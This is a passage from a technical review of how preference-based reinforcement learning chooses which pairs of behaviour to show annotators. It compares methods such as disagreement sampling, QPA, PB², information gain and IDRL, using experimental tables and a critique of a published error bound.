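| Oracle | Always prefers the segment with more reward |
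| Stoc | Chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer when both segments earn very little |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 10% less weight than the next one |

For Skip and Equal, the cutoff is 10% of what the current policy earns on average over a segment of that length.

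Wrong answers hurt performance most. Both learning methods in the benchmark often performed poorly with Stoc and Mistake, the simulated annotators that sometimes answer wrongly, and training the reward model on softened labels barely helped. On Quadruped, however, Skip and Equal led to better results than Oracle. An annotator who must always choose has to state a definite preference even when the difference is trivial, while a tie moves the two predicted rewards closer together.

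With the Equal annotator and 2,000 queries, disagreement and entropy sampling produced more ties than the other schemes but still led to higher returns. Hard queries can therefore be worth asking if people say "equal" when they see no difference instead of guessing.

Human annotators in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues mislabeled 5–10% of comparisons. In simulations, errors at that rate had little effect on performance in most games but seriously harmed it in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

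Labelling mistakes probably cluster on hard pairs, which is worse for uncertainty sampling than a constant error rate. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, simulated this for ordinary classification on three datasets. With clean labels, uncertainty sampling beat random selection by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, averaged over the course of labelling. On this average, it never did worse than random selection at noise levels of up to 30%, even when harder examples received more wrong labels. This is encouraging, but the simulation had no policy searching for the classifier's remaining errors, as there is when a policy trains on a reward model.

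Another response is to choose pairs that people can easily tell apart. *DAPPER* (2025) measured how people's ability to distinguish robot behaviours declines as the behaviours become more similar, and used the results to set cutoffs for its scripted annotator. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to represent segments so that clearly different ones lie far apart, and used it to find less ambiguous pairs. This method beat the alternatives with both imperfect scripted annotators and real people.

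*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) chooses queries directly from the robot's motion. It starts with random pairs of segments from the replay buffer and keeps those in which the robot's hand moves the most. It then finds each segment's main axis of motion, $v^0$ and $v^1$, and selects the pairs with the lowest cosine similarity, $d = v^0\cdot v^1$. One weakness is that two identical motions can score either 1 or −1 unless the program fixes the sign, because an axis has no front or back.

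In six simulated robot-arm tasks, this selection rule and a new exploration bonus together raised average success to 97%, compared with 54% for the same base method with disagreement sampling. Even without the bonus, the selection rule beat disagreement sampling.

That result probably arises because segments with plenty of movement contain more information about the task than segments in which the robot barely moves. Easier questions cannot explain it, because the scripted annotator in the main experiments judged every pair perfectly. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, performance fell sharply. The design was originally meant to help people make fewer mistakes by giving them clearer pairs, but a test with a fixed error rate cannot show whether it does.

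Choosing only easy pairs is also a problem, since the reward model may already predict the answers correctly. A simple compromise is to multiply disagreement by the chance of a usable answer. A pair with variance 0.10 that people can judge half the time would score 0.05, while a pair with variance 0.07 that they can judge 90% of the time would score 0.063 and rank higher.

### What disagreement does well

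Disagreement takes little compute to measure with networks of the size used in these control tasks. Scoring 700 pairs of 50-step segments with three models takes 210,000 reward predictions, whereas estimating $V(q)$ for the same pairs would take at least 1,400 training runs. The main extra compute is for training several reward models, which is modest in control tasks but can be large for language models.

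Querying where reward models disagree also doesn't require predicting the policy. This can help when an annotator's mistaken answer has caused the policy to stop taking the best route. The replay buffer still holds old runs of that route, and if the models disagree about them, the annotator gets another chance to correct the score.

The formula also works with any query pool. A designer can apply it to the latest runs instead of the whole buffer, or to simulated runs of several candidate policies.

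## Querying what the current policy does

Hu and colleagues argued for dropping old behaviour from the query pool, which is the simplest way to change the pool. They use the term *query-policy misalignment* for queries that show behaviour the current policy rarely or never produces. Answers to such queries may make the reward model more accurate on average, but they do little to improve the policy.

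The problem mainly affects off-policy systems, since on-policy systems compare fresh behaviour anyway.

### A navigation task with eight queries

Hu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in the small navigation task described earlier. The point starts at (1, 1) and should reach (10, 10). The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal, and a scripted annotator uses it to compare five-step segments. The annotator answers eight queries, one at a time.

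Hu and colleagues ran PEBBLE with random selection, with disagreement sampling, and with a rule that picks only recently collected segments. All versions chose the first query at random. For the next four queries, they plotted the chosen segments against the places the policy was visiting at the time. Random selection and disagreement sampling typically picked segments outside that area, while the recent segments lay inside it. The policy trained on the recent segments improved much faster.

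The reward learned from recent segments differed from the true reward. It penalized detours more strictly than distance to the goal does, so it better guided a policy whose remaining fault was taking detours.

### How QPA works

The full method, Query-Policy Alignment (QPA), modifies PEBBLE in about 20 lines of code. It draws query pairs at random from the latest 10 runs in most tasks, and from the latest 30 or 60 in robot-arm tasks. It does not measure disagreement between reward models, so it needs only one.

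In these experiments, PEBBLE's pool held the latest 100 runs rather than the whole replay buffer, so on most tasks the comparison is between recent and very recent behaviour. In the walking task, a run lasts 1,000 steps and the annotator answers ten queries every 20,000 steps. QPA's pool of the latest ten runs therefore covers the second half of what the policy has done since the last session, while PEBBLE's can reach back five sessions. A random pair from PEBBLE's pool has about a 1% chance of coming entirely from the latest ten runs.

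QPA also changes how the policy learns. Off-policy algorithms train a *value function* $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The policy then shifts towards actions with high values. To train the value function, QPA draws half of each batch from the recent runs and half from the whole replay buffer. After 200,000 steps, the latest 10,000 make up 5% of the buffer but about 52% of each batch. Once the annotator has answered the last query, QPA returns to sampling the whole buffer evenly.

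QPA's remaining change is to reuse each answer. It cuts 20 pairs of snippets, each 35 to 45 steps long, from each labelled pair of 50-step segments and gives them all the original pair's answer. Some of those answers will be wrong, because the better segment may not be better in every part.

### Results and their spread

Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and with SURF, a 2022 method that adds the reward model's confident predictions to the training labels. A scripted annotator answered all the queries. The table gives the average and standard deviation over five runs of the scores at the end of training. Scores are returns for the locomotion tasks and success rates in per cent for the two robot-arm tasks at the bottom.

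| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Training on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 ± 20 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
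| Door-unlock | 2,000 | 74 ± 38 | 51 ± 38 | 80 ± 38 | 100 ± 0 |
| Drawer-open | 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 | 92 ± 17 |

On Walker-walk with 100 labels, QPA beat PEBBLE by 414 points. If the spread mostly reflects differences between the five runs, the standard error of that gap is about 94 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. QPA beat SURF by 192 points, about twice the standard error of that gap. On Door-unlock, QPA beat PEBBLE by six percentage points with a standard error of about 24, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better.

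QPA had the highest average of the three methods in all 15 combinations of task and label budget that Hu and colleagues tabulated. That consistency is better evidence than most of the individual results, although several combinations share a task.

On the two Quadruped tasks, QPA at first learned faster than a policy trained on the true reward. Hu and colleagues suggest that the learned reward captures longer-term consequences, whereas a policy given a reward for each single step has to work them out. QPA lost its lead because its improvement stalled once the annotator stopped answering. When the annotator kept answering throughout training, QPA finished ahead of the true-reward policy on Quadruped-run.

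### Query selection on its own

The table describes the full method, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from better queries. For that, Hu and colleagues added only the new selection rule to PEBBLE and tested it on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run. They also measured how well the queries matched the current policy, using the log-likelihood of the recorded actions,

$$\log \pi(\sigma) = \sum_{t}\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

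A 50-step segment scores about −5 if the policy would take each recorded action with probability 0.9, and about −35 if that probability is 0.5. PEBBLE's queries scored low. Queries chosen by the new rule scored substantially higher, and returns also improved considerably.

This test changed the acquisition function as well as the pool, because PEBBLE used disagreement sampling and the new rule draws at random. The smaller pool probably accounts for most of the improvement, since Lee and colleagues had found disagreement sampling no better than random on Walker and Cheetah. It is less clear whether the smaller pool would help as much on harder tasks, where disagreement sampling had helped.

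When Hu and colleagues added the components one at a time, recent queries improved the results, but the best performance also required the change to value-function training. Reusing answers helped in most tasks but not all. Training the value function on more recent data slightly improved results in some tasks even without recent queries, so part of QPA's advantage does not come from the choice of queries.

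QPA normally takes every query pair from recent runs. In another experiment, taking 20% or 50% of the pairs from the entire replay buffer, which also holds older behaviour, lowered performance on locomotion tasks. Hu and colleagues had considered that such queries might uncover rewarding behaviour that the policy was missing, but random draws from the buffer find it only by chance.

With a pool of 50 runs, the advantage disappeared on Quadruped-run, but the pool can also be too small. Reducing it from ten runs to five did not always improve performance, possibly because the segments were too similar for comparisons to be informative.

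Hu and colleagues also tested QPA on Cheetah-run with 100 preferences from two of their own team, who could skip pairs that were too hard to judge. QPA again learned from fewer answers than PEBBLE. The robot also moved more naturally than one trained on scripted answers, which sometimes rolled over while running. The script considered only forward speed, so it ranked a robot sliding forward on the ground above one standing still. This is encouraging, but it is only one task, and the annotators had designed the method.

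### The error bound

To explain why accuracy near the current policy should help, Hu and colleagues give a bound on errors in the value function. Let $Q^{\pi}_{r}$ be the current policy's value function under the true reward, $Q^{\pi}_{\hat r}$ the one under the learned reward, and $\hat Q$ the estimate that training actually produces. If

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}|\hat r-r|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}|Q^{\pi}_{\hat r}-\hat Q|\le\alpha,$$

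then the bound states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}|Q^{\pi}_{r}-\hat Q|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha.$$

Recent queries are meant to reduce $\varepsilon$, and training the value function on recent data is meant to reduce $\alpha$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the average value error would be at most 1.5.

The proof starts from the fact that a value is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value one step later. The reward error therefore changes the value by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, plus $\gamma$ times the average change one step later. Repeating this argument for each later step bounds the average change in value by $\varepsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

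Each repetition assumes that the states and actions one step later have the same distribution $d^{\pi}$ as before. This is roughly true for a robot that has settled into a steady walk, but false for a point that travels from a start to a goal. It is also generally false for the discounted visitation distribution, which gives the most weight to early steps.

The bound can fail in that case. Suppose a run never returns to the same state and the reward model is wrong only about the 200th step. The error affects the values of all 200 steps up to that point. It is discounted more heavily at earlier steps, but those steps have more weight in $d^{\pi}$, and the two effects cancel exactly. Each step contributes $\varepsilon$, so the average value error is $200\varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the stated bound is only $100\varepsilon$. For runs of $H$ steps, the same reasoning gives a safe limit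 of $H\varepsilon$, which is ten times the stated bound for a 1,000-step run.

Hu and colleagues offer the bound as intuition, which still holds after this correction because a smaller reward error on the policy's own behaviour limits the error in its estimated value. But an accurate value for the current policy doesn't guarantee a better policy. Improving the policy requires comparing the actions it usually takes with others it rarely takes, and an average over $d^{\pi}$ gives little weight to the rare ones. If the policy takes the best action 1% of the time, undervaluing that action by 5 adds only 0.05 to the average error. The bound on regret has the same implication, since it depends on the best and optimized policies, not the current one.

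### Following the policy into a dead end

QPA queries the current policy's behaviour and does not predict how that behaviour will change. In the walking task, the answers to one set of queries guide the next 20,000 steps of training, and the policy may have changed considerably by the end of them. If the policy settles on mediocre behaviour, QPA will keep asking about that behaviour.

*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) showed this happening in a maze. After the same four queries, QPA and the paper's own method both learned reward models that favoured the upper-left part of the maze, which was not where the highest rewards were. After 20 queries, QPA's policy was still stuck there, while the paper's method had found a path to the high-reward region. Average returns with 20 queries were 146 ± 29 for the paper's method, 111 ± 14 for QPA and 98 ± 53 for PEBBLE. PEBBLE's larger pool of past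 runs didn't solve the problem, presumably because few of those runs had taken the right path either.

They also repeated the comparison of QPA and PEBBLE in a navigation task almost identical to the original. The table gives returns over five runs, and values closer to zero are better.

| Queries | PEBBLE | QPA | PB² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | −324 ± 66 | −406 ± 165 | −211 ± 59 |
| 6 | −156 ± 41 | −285 ± 160 | −141 ± 49 |
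| 8 | −196 ± 96 | −235 ± 155 | −179 ± 71 |
| 10 | −165 ± 71 | −112 ± 24 | −127 ± 19 |

With eight queries, the number in the original demonstration, QPA no longer had an advantage over PEBBLE, and it did better only with ten. None of the gaps between those two methods exceeds twice its standard error, so the results don't show that QPA is worse, but they make the original demonstration less persuasive. Segment length may explain part of the difference. Driss and colleagues used segments of 20 to 50 steps instead of five, and the point can reach the goal in ten steps, so a longer segment can show a complete attempt, which is informative even if it is old.

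Their remedy is to train three policies on the same reward model. One maximizes only predicted reward. The other two earn a bonus when a classifier can identify the policy from the states it visits, provided their predicted return is at least 90% of the first policy's. The annotator then compares recent segments from different policies. These segments all show current behaviour, but they cover more than one way of doing the task.

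It also makes the pairs easier to judge. With an error-free scripted annotator, PB² and QPA performed about equally well on locomotion tasks. Driss and colleagues then made the annotator answer at random whenever two returns were within 10% of each other. On Walker-walk, PB² reached about 750, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. Recent runs of a single policy tend to resemble each other, so more of QPA's queries are likely to get random answers.

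The bonus was essential. When Driss and colleagues gave each policy its own reward model from an ensemble and removed the bonus, the results were close to QPA's. The reward models had become so similar that the policies behaved alike.

### Likelihood, resets and nearby behaviour

Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) also follow the policy, but in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* they select queries by their likelihood under the current policy. Their method, PoLiCER, can in principle keep an old segment if the policy would still act the same way, and reject a recent one if the policy has since changed. However, any likelihood based only on actions doesn't measure whether the policy still reaches the states in the segment.

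Heo and colleagues nevertheless found that selecting only behaviour close to the current policy makes the guidance too local. The reward model overfits the earliest answers, and the value function then overestimates returns. PoLiCER therefore selectively resets the reward model and its value function, using the value function's outputs to decide when. Resetting a network discards what it has learned and lets it relearn from the stored data, which reduces the influence of the earliest answers. The combination outperformed earlier methods on locomotion and robot-arm tasks.

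Resets can correct a reward model that has learned the wrong thing from its data, but they can't provide preferences about behaviour that nobody has compared. Zhu, Liu and colleagues address that gap in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They found that a reward model's errors on unfamiliar behaviour close to the current policy directly misdirect the policy's next updates. Their method encourages the policy to explore poorly sampled behaviour just beyond what it does now, then mixes familiar and unfamiliar behaviour in the queries. It used labels more efficiently than the baselines in continuous control tasks.

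### Evidence for searching the whole buffer

The results of *UBP2* appear to contradict the case for recent queries. Its selection rule ranks pairs from the whole replay buffer, without favouring recent ones. The score adds the average and the standard deviation of its reward models' predictions, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the annotator will prefer the first segment:

$$\text{score} = \operatorname{mean}(p) + \operatorname{sd}(p).$$

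Across ten robot-arm tasks, switching off this rule lowered the average success rate from 76.1% to 69.3%. Success rates fell on every task, but more than a third of the total drop came from one task, pushing an object into a hole. The rule also beat disagreement and entropy sampling on difficult tasks.

$p$ measures only whether one segment beats the other, so the score does not favour high predicted reward as the paper says it should. Two poor segments can score highly if one is clearly less bad. The rule can also favour a pair on which the models' predictions already agree. If three models all predict 0.95, the pair scores 0.95, while a pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 scores only 0.83. The rule may succeed partly because it shows annotators clear contrasts between good and bad behaviour, and not only because it searches the whole buffer.

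The experiments did not include QPA or any version restricted to recent behaviour. *UBP2* shares three tasks with Hu and colleagues, but the numbers aren't comparable because *UBP2* averages success over the whole of training, while Hu and colleagues report success at the end.

### Old behaviour and untried behaviour

The results conflict much less once we separate behaviour the policy has abandoned from behaviour it has not yet tried. Both lie outside the current policy's visitation distribution. Performance fell when Hu and colleagues added queries about the replay buffer, which mostly held abandoned behaviour. PB² and the method of Zhu, Liu and colleagues improved performance by generating new behaviour near the current policy and querying it.

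The replay buffer in *UBP2* is also unusual because it contains many deliberate attempts at things that might work. The system plans with a learned simulator of the environment, choosing actions for which either the predicted return or the uncertainty is high. An ordinary policy's past runs are mostly failures that it has already learned to avoid. Hu and colleagues also drew their exploratory queries at random, whereas *UBP2* ranked the pairs, which makes useful ones easier to find in a large buffer.

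Larger label budgets may help too. *UBP2* used between 500 and 10,000 labels per task, enough that some could go to behaviour that proves irrelevant. But label budget can't be the whole explanation, because PEBBLE did at least as well as QPA in the repeated navigation task with the fewest queries.

How quickly data on old behaviour becomes less useful also depends on the task. In experiments with teams of language models, *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) found that older preference data hurt performance on two tasks, made no clear difference on a third, and helped one of two methods on a fourth. On the third task, training converged quickly, so even the early data contained many good responses.

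A direct test would fill the buffer with the same planner and vary only how queries are chosen, drawing them from recent runs or the whole buffer, at random or by the *UBP2* score. Repeating the test with an ordinary policy in place of the planner would show how much the planner contributes. If random draws from the planner's recent runs did as well as ranking the whole buffer, the advantage would come from trying promising behaviour and not from keeping old behaviour in the pool.

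## Information gain about rewards and about policies

A good query pool keeps people from judging irrelevant behaviour, but a program still has to rank the pairs in it. Disagreement and entropy rank pairs by how hard the answer is to predict. Information gain ranks them by how much the answer should reveal about a quantity the designer chooses. Early methods used the reward function. Later ones used something closer to the policy, such as the difference in return between two candidate policies.

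### What an answer reveals

Let $\psi$ be the quantity of interest, $q$ a query and $y$ its answer. The information gain, also called mutual information, is the expected fall in the entropy of $\psi$:

$$I(\psi; y \mid q) = H(\psi) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[H(\psi \mid y)\right].$$

Information measured with natural logarithms is expressed in *nats*. A fair coin flip provides $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, which is also the most that the answer to a two-way comparison can provide.

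Using this formula directly would mean updating the belief about $\psi$ for every possible answer to every candidate query. Mutual information is symmetric, however, so a program can compute it from predicted answers instead:

$$I(\psi; y \mid q) = \underbrace{H(y \mid q)}_{\text{uncertainty about the answer}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\psi}\left[H(y \mid q, \psi)\right]}_{\text{uncertainty left if } \psi \text{ were known}}.$$

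If $\psi$ is the whole reward function, the only uncertainty left about the answer once $\psi$ is known is the annotator's hesitation. A query therefore scores highly when the program cannot predict the answer but the annotator can give it confidently.

The three sets of predictions used earlier to compare variance and entropy show the effect of the subtraction, treating the three reward models as equally likely:

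| Predictions of three models | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

Like the variance, information gain is zero whenever the models agree, so it also misses errors that they all share.

### Volume removal and reward parameters

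Robotics researchers developed these scores for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, $R(\sigma) = w\cdot\phi(\sigma)$. For a self-driving car, the features might be speed, position in the lane and distance to other cars. The program only has to learn a few weights, and it can represent its uncertainty as a large sample of possible weight vectors.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose queries by *volume removal*. Each answer shrinks the probability of every weight vector in proportion to how poorly that vector predicted it. The program picks the query that should remove the most probability in total. For two options, the expected share removed is

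$$1-\bar P^2-(1-\bar P)^2 = 2\bar P(1-\bar P),$$

where $\bar P$ is the average predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first option. In a driving simulation, the method converged on the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose queries actively or did not construct new trajectories for them.

This score depends only on $\bar P$ and peaks at 0.5, so it ranks pairs exactly as entropy sampling on the average prediction does and has the same weakness. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that comparing a trajectory with itself achieves the highest possible score. They attribute volume removal's practical success to imperfect optimization, which often stops at another query that happens to be informative. The method may also choose options that differ but that people cannot tell apart. If a household robot's ideal speed could be anything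 from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal may ask people to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain about the weights, which is zero when the options are identical. They tested both on four simulated tasks, with 100 random weight vectors as the true preferences. Information gain learned the weights faster on every task, whether or not the simulated annotator could answer "about equal".

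They also ran a study in which 15 people judged simulated driving and throwing, and 12 judged a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 queries from each method in a random order. People found the information-gain queries easier on all three tasks, and after the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour learned from those queries. The study did not include random queries, which is a significant omission because information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random selection in the simulations.

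A score measured in nats also gives a natural stopping point. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each query's information gain and stop once no query's gain exceeds its penalty. The designer must set the penalty by deciding how many nats justify taking a few seconds of someone's time.

Papers disagree about how close this method comes to the best possible sequence of queries. Bıyık and colleagues proved that picking the most informative query each time is nearly optimal. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) cites a later paper by Bıyık and others for the view that no guarantee is known. The disagreement may come from how the proof treats earlier answers. The proof assumes diminishing returns, meaning that a query never becomes more valuable because of queries asked before it. That holds on average for a list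 of queries fixed in advance. But a robot chooses each query after seeing the previous answers, and an answer can make a particular next query more valuable.

### Information that does not change the policy

Knowing more about the reward does not necessarily improve the policy, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random vectors of reward weights for a driving task. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values. A query can therefore rule out many weight vectors without changing what the car does.

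For example, suppose a reward has three independent weights, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, with mean zero and variances of 4, 1 and 1. The two remaining candidate policies collect the same amount of feature 1, but one collects an extra unit of feature 2 and the other an extra unit of feature 3. The difference in their returns is $\Delta = w_2 - w_3$, which has a variance of 2.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each answer is a number equal to the true reward or reward difference plus noise with variance 1. If a query measures a quantity with variance $v$, its answer gives $\tfrac12\ln(1+v)$ nats of information about the weights.

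A query about feature 1 yields $\tfrac12\ln 5 = 0.80$ nats about the weights and none about $\Delta$. A query that compares feature 2 with feature 3 yields $\tfrac12\ln 3 = 0.55$ nats about the weights, all of which is also information about $\Delta$, because the query measures only $\Delta$.

Before any query, both policies have the same expected return, so the designer can only guess which is better. Knowing $\Delta$ exactly would raise the expected return by $\mathbb{E}[\max(\Delta,0)] = \sqrt{2}/\sqrt{2\pi} = 0.56$. After comparing features 2 and 3, the designer's best estimate of $\Delta$ has a variance of $4/3$, rather than the 2 it would have if $\Delta$ were known exactly, so choosing the policy that looks better raises the expected return by $\sqrt{4/3}/\sqrt{2\pi} = 0.46$.

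| Query | Nats about the weights | Nats about $\Delta$ | Expected return added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2 alone | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Feature 2 against feature 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

A program that maximizes information about the weights would therefore start with the one query in the table that cannot improve the policy. Errors about feature 1 likewise don't affect the regret bound, since both policies collect the same amount of that feature.

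Two-way answers would provide fewer nats of information, but feature 1 would still rank first under the Bradley-Terry model. Its weight varies most, so the annotator is likely to have a clear preference that the program cannot predict.

Here the program wastes only one query. After it asks about feature 1, asking again would gain 0.29 nats, so it asks for the useful comparison next. If there were 20 features like feature 1, it would ask about all 20 first. The waste grows with the number of uncertain features that do not distinguish the candidate policies.

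### Scoring queries by the resulting behaviour

The idea of scoring queries by the behaviour they lead to is older than volume removal. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had a robot demonstrate one new run at a time, and an expert judged whether it beat the best run so far. For a new run $x$ and the best earlier run $b$, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\max\left(w\cdot\phi(x),\; w\cdot\phi(b)\right)\right].$$

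This score is the expected value of whichever run the expert prefers, assuming the expert makes no mistakes. A new run scores well if it has a reasonable chance of being much better than the old one. If the two runs came from the candidate policies in the example above, the score would exceed the expected value of either run by 0.56, the full value of perfect knowledge.

Averaging over every weight vector consistent with the answers required too much computation, so Akrour and colleagues used one representative vector for each of the two possible answers. They tested the method on driving an underpowered car up a hill and on choosing drug doses for simulated cancer patients. With a scripted expert, the method needed about 15 comparisons to match inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that starts with an expert's demonstration of the task.

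Wilde and colleagues instead choose queries by how much a wrong weight vector would hurt performance. Their program samples weight vectors and finds the best path for each. For every pair of vectors, it calculates how badly each one's best path would do if the other vector were correct. It adds the two losses and multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both vectors, which lowers the score of pairs that include an unlikely vector. The annotator then compares the two paths from the highest-scoring pair.

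The experiments compared this *maximum regret* rule with information gain about the weights over ten queries, with 200 repetitions of each experiment using simulated users. On a driving task with four features, the two did equally well. On a version with more features, information gain improved little after the sixth query, while maximum regret brought the average path error close to zero by the eighth. In a navigation task with 19 weights, maximum regret found the best path in nearly every trial after five queries, while information gain still had an average error of about 0.15 after eight. The two methods estimated the 19 weights equally poorly, so maximum regret did better only because it learned the weights that affected the path.

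The maximum-regret queries were also easier to answer. In the four-feature driving task, simulated users chose the truly better path 94% of the time with maximum regret and 84% with information gain. Two paths with a large potential regret usually differ clearly in value, which makes the better one easier to pick even though the score has no term for the annotator's uncertainty.

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, found that maximum regret did worse in their replication than Wilde and colleagues had reported. They could not determine why, because the original code was not public and their version differed in several ways. For example, it measured regret as a difference in returns instead of a ratio, since ratios are not meaningful when rewards can be negative.

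Maximum regret also requires people to compare two complete runs, each the best under some reward function. Comparing short segments or old recordings might settle the same question more clearly, but this rule cannot select them.

### Finding the policies to tell apart

Lindner and colleagues' method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), separates the policies to be distinguished from the behaviour shown to the annotator. In their example, a robot collects food for someone and has time for only four moves. Two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and miss the pear, but one collects the apple and the other collects the corn. The robot therefore needs to ask about only the apple and the corn, whereas learning every reward would take four queries.

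The standard version represents beliefs about rewards as a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. It repeats the first five of these steps for every query:

1. Draw several reward functions at random from the current belief, typically five, and train a policy on each. This is *Thompson sampling*, and the resulting policies are the candidates.
2. Run each candidate policy to estimate the vector $f^{\pi}$, which records how often it reaches each state. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards gives the policy's return.
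3. Pick the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain, as measured by
$$\operatorname{Var}\left[\hat G(\pi_1)-\hat G(\pi_2)\right] = (f^{\pi_1}-f^{\pi_2})^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(f^{\pi_1}-f^{\pi_2}).$$
4. Calculate how uncertain that difference would remain after each query in the pool, and pick the query that leaves the least uncertainty.
5. Ask the annotator and update the belief about rewards.
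6. After the last answer, train the final policy on the average predicted reward.

If the belief is Gaussian, the calculation in step 4 is exact, and there is no need to consider each possible answer separately because the remaining variance does not depend on the annotator's answer. Statisticians call this kind of criterion *c-optimality*, and maximizing information about all the weights corresponds to *D-optimality*.

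Lindner and colleagues choose queries that maximize information about the difference in return between policies. They rejected the more obvious choice, maximizing information about which policy is best, because tracking a probability for every possible policy is generally infeasible. That choice could also waste queries on deciding between policies that are almost equally good. Using the difference in return avoids both problems.

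Thompson sampling also reduces the danger of ruling out the best policy too early. A mistaken answer makes some reward functions less likely but rarely impossible, so their policies can come up again in a later draw, unless the program draws its candidates only once. A policy with a 10% probability of being best under the current belief has a $1-0.9^5 = 41\%$ chance of being among five fresh candidates.

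### Results and computing costs

The clearest test used two simulated robots, Swimmer and Ant, that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A scripted expert rated short clips numerically instead of comparing them. Every method chose from clips of the same exploration policy moving along the corridor, so the results depend on how each method scores queries, not on its query pool. The table shows regret after 20 queries, with the margins that Lindner and colleagues report.

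| Method | Swimmer-Corridor | Ant-Corridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random queries | 11.8 ± 0.9 | 15 ± 1 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 0.5 |
| IDRL, 20 candidate updates | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 0.8 |
| IDRL, 4 updates | 2.8 ± 0.7 | 5 ± 1 |
| IDRL, 2 updates | 5.1 ± 0.6 | 8 ± 1 |
| IDRL, 1 update | 7.6 ± 0.8 | 12 ± 1 |

Information gain about the reward did no better than random selection. Both methods spread their queries along the whole corridor, while IDRL started with clips near the robot's starting point and moved farther along as the learned policy began to travel. In smaller test environments, IDRL produced better policies than the other methods, even though its reward model usually had a larger average error across all states.

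Most of IDRL's benefit depends on updating the candidate policies more than once. With a single update at the start, IDRL kept about 45% of its advantage over random queries in Swimmer-Corridor and 23% in Ant-Corridor. With four updates, it kept nearly all of the advantage in Swimmer-Corridor and about three-quarters in Ant-Corridor.

Each IDRL update requires training new policies. A full run took about 40 hours on either Swimmer or Ant, compared with two to three hours for the simpler methods. With one update, a run took about 20 hours on Swimmer and about 10 on Ant. The extra computing saves very little of an annotator's time if each answer takes a few seconds, since 20 such answers take less than two minutes. Asking many more random queries could cost less than the extra computing. IDRL makes more sense when each answer needs a specialist or a physical experiment.

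In the driving simulation from earlier research, IDRL also found better policies with fewer queries, but its advantage over information gain about the reward was small. The simulation's reward has only a few features, so few of them can be irrelevant.

Lindner and colleagues also built a version for neural networks. It treats only the network's last layer as uncertain, approximates that uncertainty with a Gaussian, and keeps three candidate policies that continue training alongside the main one. They tested it on eight standard control tasks with 1,400 scripted comparisons. On average across the tasks, it learned good policies significantly faster than selecting queries at random or by information gain about the reward.

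Results varied by task. IDRL was clearly better than random selection on Hopper, about equal on Walker2d and worse on HalfCheetah, the only task on which Lindner and colleagues had tuned IDRL's settings. The query pool matters here too, because IDRL could also choose queries from the behaviour of its candidate policies, and the other methods could not. Removing that behaviour from the pool usually made IDRL worse but improved its results on Swimmer. Each IDRL run took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, four times as long as the other methods.

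The results are probably weaker partly because many of these tasks mainly reward forward speed. Such a simple reward has few irrelevant details that queries can skip, so targeting the policy helps less. Lindner and colleagues had avoided the standard locomotion tasks in their Gaussian experiments because that reward was too easy to learn. A last-layer approximation may also underestimate the network's uncertainty about unfamiliar behaviour.

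### Rewards that must work elsewhere

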